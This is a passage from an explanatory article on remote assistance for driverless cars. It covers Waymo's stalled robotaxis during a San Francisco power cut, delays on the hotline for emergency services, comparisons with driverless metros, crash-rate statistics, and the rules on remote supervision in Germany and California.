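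Waymo has not published the number of requests or the longest wait. At a minute per answer, 70 agents could have answered one question from each of the 829 cars in about 12 minutes. The trouble lasted much longer, so cars probably sent repeated requests, or answers took longer, or fewer agents were free. Lost connections may also have contributed, since the power cut disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

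The hotline for emergency services also caused delays. The city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, an average of five minutes per call. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. In June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, which fits his view. But engineers had also designed the cars to wait for confirmation. Waymo said it had added that check out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

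Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in requests, and can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager said cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent the same queue from forming again, though it also removes a human check at junctions where the software is unsure. An earthquake or a flood could still produce thousands of requests of a kind nobody has prepared for.

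### What a remote worker can grasp in seconds

Bainbridge described control-room operators who came in early to get a feel for the process. A remote agent cannot prepare this way, because each request may concern a different car on a street the agent has never seen.

The evidence on how well people manage this is limited but fairly encouraging. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports a test of a prototype workstation with 34 people who had the professional background that German law requires for the job. The participants gained sufficient situation awareness and resolved simulated requests quickly, even while doing a second task. However, the scenarios were typical ones, and the workstation was designed specifically for this work.

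Other experiments cover monitoring and heavier workloads. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), Colley, Westhauser and colleagues had 23 people try three ways of guiding vehicles through roadworks, with up to four requests at once. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people at Cranfield University in England watched several camera views and reported hazards around a simulated car or drone, wearing a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. They had no controls to operate, so their task was closer to traditional monitoring than to the work of a Waymo agent.

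Experiments with groups of this size can help designers choose between displays, but they can't measure rare mistakes. An agent who gives one wrong answer in a thousand would probably look perfect in any of them. In the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, which makes 2,400 requests a day, that error rate would mean two or three wrong answers daily.

### Driverless metros

Metro operators moved their staff off trains and into control rooms decades ago. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981 and Lille in France in 1983. Controllers on such lines watch the whole service, talk to passengers and send colleagues to trains that have stopped.

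They can do this because the track is closed. Fences, tunnels and often platform doors keep people away from the trains. A train with a problem can usually stop where it is, and the signalling holds the next one back. A power cut may strand every train on the line and leave passengers to walk out through a tunnel, but the stranded trains won't block the road for ambulances.

Metro controllers also see how one stopped train affects the others, whereas a Waymo agent handles one car's request and then returns to a pool of agents. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the San Francisco power cut. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move certain cars before others, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

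Even on a closed track, a driverless train can fail without any warning to its controllers. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control equipment had registered the change as complete, so the controllers received no warning.

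### The crash record

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. To calculate the human rate, Waymo's researchers use police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. This largely avoids the mismatch of roads in Tesla's comparison. Serious crashes are also less likely to go unreported than minor ones.

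The difference is too large to dismiss, but its size is uncertain because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had three, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's count would run from about 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could then be anywhere between 71% and 98%.

Deaths are rarer still. Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, but the earlier calculation required 275 million miles without a death. Smaller fleets have much less evidence. Nuro reported 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents, which is too few to conclude much about serious crashes. Its claim also leaves out any crash that was someone else's fault.

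Waymo's figure covers the software and the remote staff together, so it cannot show how much the staff contribute. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out the car that passed the school bus in Austin and the one that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### Legal duties in Germany and California

After the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators needed to govern how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The United States has no federal standards for how they use these staff.

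Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless operation in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue by itself, it must propose a manoeuvre and supply enough information for the supervisor to decide whether to allow it. If the vehicle puts itself into a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once and take any steps needed for road safety.

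In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules that place most duties on the company. Its *Order to Adopt* distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives a vehicle information or advice, from a remote driver, who brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists licensing and training requirements for both. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

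The 30-second rule covers the hotline that kept a dispatcher on the line for 53 minutes, but not requests from the cars themselves. For those, a company that wants to run driverless cars must describe its remote operations in a safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe. It must give the average and maximum signal delay, but only a "broad summary" of matters such as response times. The cars in San Francisco were stuck because of slow responses, and a company could meet the signal-delay requirement without revealing how long its cars might wait for an answer.
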